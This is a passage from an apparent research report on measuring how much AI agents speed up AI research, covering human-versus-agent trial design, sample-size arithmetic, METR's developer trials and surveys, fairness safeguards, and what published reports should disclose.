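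The conclusion depends heavily on how much of the research still needs people. If a company has no human researchers and splits its spending evenly between experiments and AI researchers, a value of 0.21 for the second effect gives a total of 0.18, which is above the threshold. If a third of the spending still goes to people and the rest is split evenly, even the highest value, 0.3, gives a total of only 0.150.

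Both forecasts also assume that better judgement keeps multiplying the value of compute, however little compute each researcher has. TasteVal supports this for experiments that take an hour or two on one GPU. But if progress depends on a minimum number of near-frontier training runs, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, better judgement can eliminate only the wasted runs, and a human laboratory with more years to plan would face the same limit.

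## How could a human-only comparison be run?

Forecasts for whole laboratories depend on how much people would achieve with more time, which nobody has measured. A trial could measure this on smaller problems by giving people and agents the same experiment compute and giving some of the people much more time. TasteVal is the closest existing trial, but all its experts worked under the same 120-hour limit as the models.

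### How many people would it take?

An expert attempt in TasteVal cost $9,123, so the price of a trial depends mostly on how many attempts it needs. Suppose the organisers record how much experiment compute each run uses to reach a fixed score, and take the logarithm. Assume that these logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, so a run one standard deviation worse than usual needs 2.7 times as much compute. If one side really is m times as efficient as the other, the number of runs per side that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% test, is

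n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln m)².

| True difference | Runs per side | Cost of the human side | Cost of the agent side at $282 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 23 | $210,000 | $6,500 |
| 1.5 times | 96 | $876,000 | $27,000 |

The comparison doesn't need equal numbers of human and agent runs, because agent runs are cheap. With five agent runs for each human run, 14 human runs are enough to detect a 2.3x difference and 58 are enough to detect a 1.5x difference. The organisers need at least 12 human runs for the 2.3x difference and 48 for the 1.5x difference, however many agent runs they add.

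The number of runs needed depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. If it were 1.5, the numbers in the table would rise to 51 and 215 runs per side. A small pilot with a few people would be worth paying for to measure this spread before fixing the size of the trial.

If all of these runs used a single problem, the result would hold only for that problem. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 on TasteVal, 1.15 to 4.37 over seven tasks, implies that the logarithm of its multiplier has a standard deviation of about 0.9 across tasks. With that much variation, a trial would need about 39 tasks to detect an average difference of 1.5x. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing and building each of their eight tasks, so preparing 39 tasks would take nearly 1,200 hours.

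Recruiting enough qualified people may be harder than funding the trial. TasteVal recruited 24 experts for eight subjects, and the NanoGPT time track had only 38 contributors in two years. A trial that needs 96 people who already know one specialised problem probably can't find them. A participant can attempt several unrelated problems, but can't repeat one because they would no longer be new to it. Accepting less experienced people would change the baseline, which is why Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want researchers to report participants' skill level in every such trial. They also warn that results from different years will be hard to compare, because human performance is less reproducible than a model's.

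### People who won't work without AI

Becker and co-authors at METR (2026) explain why the organisation had to redesign its trials of AI coding tools. The first trial ran from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed their planned tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Fortune reported that the 16 developers expected AI to make them faster. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). That result describes tools from early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest.

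A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR doesn't trust these figures. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

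For example, a developer might have eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, a saving of 50%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. The missing tasks and developers are probably those that benefit most from AI, so METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the real speed-up.

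In a trial of AI research, the same selection would make the human-only arm too strong. The people who agreed to join would be those who still work comparatively well without AI, so automation would look less useful than it is. Low pay could have the opposite effect if the best researchers turn the job down. The second developer trial paid $50 an hour, down from $150, and METR thinks the cut contributed to the refusals.

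METR is considering shorter, more intense experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't pick. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect a difference. A research trial has little choice but to assign teams this way, because a team that has solved a problem with AI can't then solve it from scratch without AI.

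### Asking people instead

When people refuse to work without AI, surveys can ask them to imagine doing so. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Each answer gives a human-equivalent time for one person. Across three versions of the question, the median gain in value was between 1.4x and 2x. The median gain in speed was higher, at 3x, probably because people also use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing.

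METR gives several reasons for caution. Two of the questions should have produced roughly equivalent answers but didn't. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions, and in the two cases where the researchers could inspect public work, they were confident that the claims were too high. The developers in the 2025 trial had also overestimated AI's effect by 40 percentage points on average, believing it had saved them about a fifth of their time when it had slowed them down.

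The Mythos Preview staff survey gave a higher figure, about 4x, but Anthropic puts the effect on overall progress below 2x because research also needs compute. Anthropic also followed up on several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what people first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

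It isn't clear what the 4x refers to, either. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that it could mean AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, or as having four times as many employees. It could also mean only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim because people without AI would have chosen different work. The essay's low-confidence estimate for the first meaning is about 1.55x, so the figure depends too much on the wording to replace a trial.

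### Keeping the comparison fair

A team described as human-only can still depend on AI, because its starting code may include parts that an agent wrote and the papers it reads may report agents' findings. A complete ban would be hard to enforce over ten weeks, and people would again refuse to take part. It is more practical to ban AI only from the part of the work that the trial is meant to measure, as TasteVal did. Letting people use a coding agent might also make recruiting easier, since METR's developers disliked programming by hand.

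Leaks are a particular danger if some people get more time than the agents. The agents finish in the first week, so their results could leak during the remaining nine. The organisers have to keep those results secret until the last team stops, and keep any staff who have seen them away from the people still working. In a public contest, they can't stop others from publishing the same idea, so an unpublished problem is safer.

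Motivation is harder to equalise. Software can restart an agent that stops early, but a person on hourly pay earns the same for a good score as for a bad one. If the work ends once a team matches the agents, people on hourly pay earn more by working slowly. A fixed fee for the whole period, with a bonus that depends on the final score, would remove that incentive. It wouldn't create the same pressure that a company's own researchers face, because their careers depend on their results.

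The last obstacle is deciding when to stop. If the agents lead for two weeks and the people lead afterwards, the reported winner depends on the day the organisers stop. Adding runs in batches and testing for a winner after each batch also makes the result less reliable. With five equal batches, each followed by a test at the 5% level, organisers will declare a false winner about 14% of the time. They should fix the end date and the number of runs in advance, or use a stricter test after each batch.

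Some teams will not have matched the agents by the end date. If the organisers leave these teams out of the average, they will underestimate the human-equivalent time, because only the faster teams remain. The same problem arises in medical trials when some patients are still alive at the end. Researchers usually record that these patients survived at least as long as they were followed, and use statistical methods that can handle such minimum times.

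### Four groups with the same compute

The table includes the slow team from the first invented example and a new group of agents that work at a human pace. Every group has 10,000 GPU-hours, and all the results are invented.

| Group | Deadline | Rounds of experiments | Cut in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast agents | 1 week | As many as they can fit in | 25% |
| Slowed agents | 1 week | About 21 | 21% |
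| People with the agents' deadline | 1 week | About 21 | 18% |
| People with much longer | 10 weeks | About 210 | 25% |

To slow the agents realistically, the organisers could run the one-week human teams first and record when each team read its results and started new experiments. They would then pair each slowed agent with one team and hold back the agent's results to match that team's timetable.

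Each comparison between groups isolates something different.

| Comparison | Gap | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fast agents and people with the same deadline | 7 points | The agents' whole advantage at one week |
| Fast agents and slowed agents | 4 points | What the extra rounds are worth to agents |
| Slowed agents and people with the same deadline | 3 points | How much better the agents choose experiments at the same pace |
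| People with ten weeks and people with one | 7 points | What the extra time is worth to people |
| Fast agents and people with ten weeks | None | Whether people catch up |

In this example, a little over half of the agents' lead comes from speed. If the slowed agents had fallen to 18%, speed would explain the whole lead. If they had stayed at 25%, the lead would come from better choices, and there would be less reason to expect extra rounds to help people catch up. The split is approximate because an extra round may help people more or less than it helps agents.

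The people with ten weeks gain time to think as well as extra rounds. Another group with ten weeks but only 21 rounds would separate the effects of the two, though it would be expensive.

The two human groups need different people. A team that knows it has ten weeks may spend the first one reading, so its score after a week is a poor guide to what it would have done with a one-week deadline. The organisers should still record the ten-week teams' best scores every day. Those scores form a returns curve, which shows when people matched the agents or, if they didn't, whether they were still improving.

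At TasteVal's rate of $119 an hour, ten weeks of one person's full-time work costs $47,600, so 23 one-person teams would cost about $1.1 million. The 23 people with one week would cost another $110,000. Each run would also use 10,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 each, or $25,000, so compute for 92 runs would cost $2.3 million, nearly twice the salaries. A problem of TasteVal's size, where a run's experiments cost $100, would be better for a first trial, but the result would be weak evidence about research that needs thousands of GPUs.

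### Inference compute, information and tools

TasteVal doesn't count the models' thinking, but a trial with slowed agents needs to limit it. Otherwise the slowed agents could think for hours while waiting for results, and comparing them with the fast agents would mix the effect of fewer rounds with the effect of more thought. Giving both groups the same total number of tokens avoids this. The organisers should also count the inference compute of any coding agent that the human participants use.

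Token limits are more reliable than dollar limits. In preliminary tests, Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change that let the Researcher model reuse text it had already processed, which cut its API costs about fivefold without changing its performance. An agent's cost in dollars can therefore depend as much on the surrounding software as on the effort the agent needed.

The main comparison can give the people and the agents equal compute for experiments, with inference compute measured separately. A second version, for laboratory managers with a fixed supply of GPUs, would also give the people the amount of compute that the agents used for inference.

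All four groups should work from the same dated collection of papers and code, and the agents should have no internet access beyond it. People can't avoid all news of their field for ten weeks, but they can record what they read, and the organisers can check that record against the winning ideas. The models' training data must also end before anyone published relevant solutions, and the starting point should be one that agents haven't already worked on. METR notes that these two conditions conflict on a public problem such as NanoGPT. A new, unpublished problem meets both, but the organisers would have no past record of human progress to check their results against.

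The permitted tools depend on what the trial is for, though banning all AI would make recruitment much harder. Chan and colleagues propose comparing people alone, agents alone and mixed teams, with rules set beforehand for who reviews or redirects whose work. A mixed team is closest to what a company would use if it gave up full automation. It is also the only group that tests whether the agents would have done better with a person involved.

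### Cheaper substitutes

Capping the agents' rounds is the cheapest option because it needs only agent runs, not people. It uses just the first two groups of the design. If the agents do just as well with 21 rounds as with hundreds, their success didn't come from speed. If their results get much worse, extra rounds clearly matter for that problem, which makes it more plausible that people could catch up with more time. But the test doesn't show how well people would choose experiments, so it can't give a human-equivalent time.

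People could also take over from an agent partway through. The organisers would give them the agent's log of, say, its first 300 experiments, then compare their progress with that of agents continuing from the same point on the same compute. A single long run can supply several starting points, and nobody has to repeat the early work. However, reading 300 results at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. The comparison also covers only the later part of the search. People inherit the agent's good ideas and blind spots, and if they had worked from the start, they might never have reached that point or might have reached a better one.

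A version that needs even less work asks people only to predict the result of the next experiment. For each of 1,173 experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same run and had them predict its score. Models have already closed half the gap between the error of a simple rule (assume the last score again) and the lowest error that random variation allows. If human experts made the same predictions, at a few minutes each, we could directly compare them with models on one part of research taste. Good predictions save compute, but they don't show whether people or models would think of better experiments.

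Keeping some of a company's projects free of automation is the only substitute that covers real research at full scale. The company would list projects, randomly choose which ones may use automated research systems, and give each project the compute it would have had anyway. Otherwise, the automated projects would take GPUs from the others and make them look slow.

The random choice has to be binding, because managers will want to exempt their most urgent projects, just as METR's developers held back the tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The projects without automation would still benefit from tools and findings from the automated ones, so the trial would underestimate the total effect of automation. Few companies have enough comparable projects, since under the earlier assumptions, detecting a 1.5x difference takes 96 projects on each side, or 24 if careful matching halves the standard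 deviation.

METR suggests a similar experiment for individuals, which would ask workers what they would accept in return for losing AI access for a month, then remove access for some of them at random. The median respondent to its survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access for a month. METR considers that figure weak evidence, but it suggests that the compensation would be substantial.

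### What a report should disclose

A reader should be able to work out from the report which of these comparisons took place. For each group, that means publishing:

- the limit on experiment compute, inference compute, calendar time, labour and scored attempts, and how much of each the group actually used
- the number of rounds, and how long people or agents took between them
- every run, including failures, and how the organisers chose the ones they feature
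- the starting code, the date of the newest information available, and the permitted tools
- how many people refused to take part, dropped out or left work unfinished
- the rule for stopping, and when the organisers decided on it

Most published systems fall well short of this. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 runnable systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Code alone doesn't show how many rounds a search took or how many attempts failed. They also identify the accounting of inference budgets as a gap in reporting.

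Surveys need the same openness. Redwood Research wants companies to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and to say whether their leaders believe the result.

For whole companies, Chan and colleagues propose measures that would help outsiders estimate the missing human effort. One is how a company divides its compute between training, experiments and internal inference, which would show how much goes to running agents. Another is compute's share of all research spending. That share could rise because agents are replacing staff, because of a larger training run, or because GPU prices changed, so it means little without the first measure. They think both would be fairly easy to collect, since companies already track these costs.

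The third measure, researchers' time, is harder to track. It would rely on software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen, which raises privacy concerns and misses any thinking done away from the computer. That omission could be serious, since one NanoGPT contributor spent about 500 hours on background thinking and conversation.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has already reported figures on productivity, AI's role in development and the resources used, though it has not said what levels would lead it to limit automation. Because compute figures are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them in confidence and publish industry-wide totals. These totals would show how quickly spending is moving from people to agents, but an auditor would need a company's own figures to estimate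 what its staff could have done without the agents.
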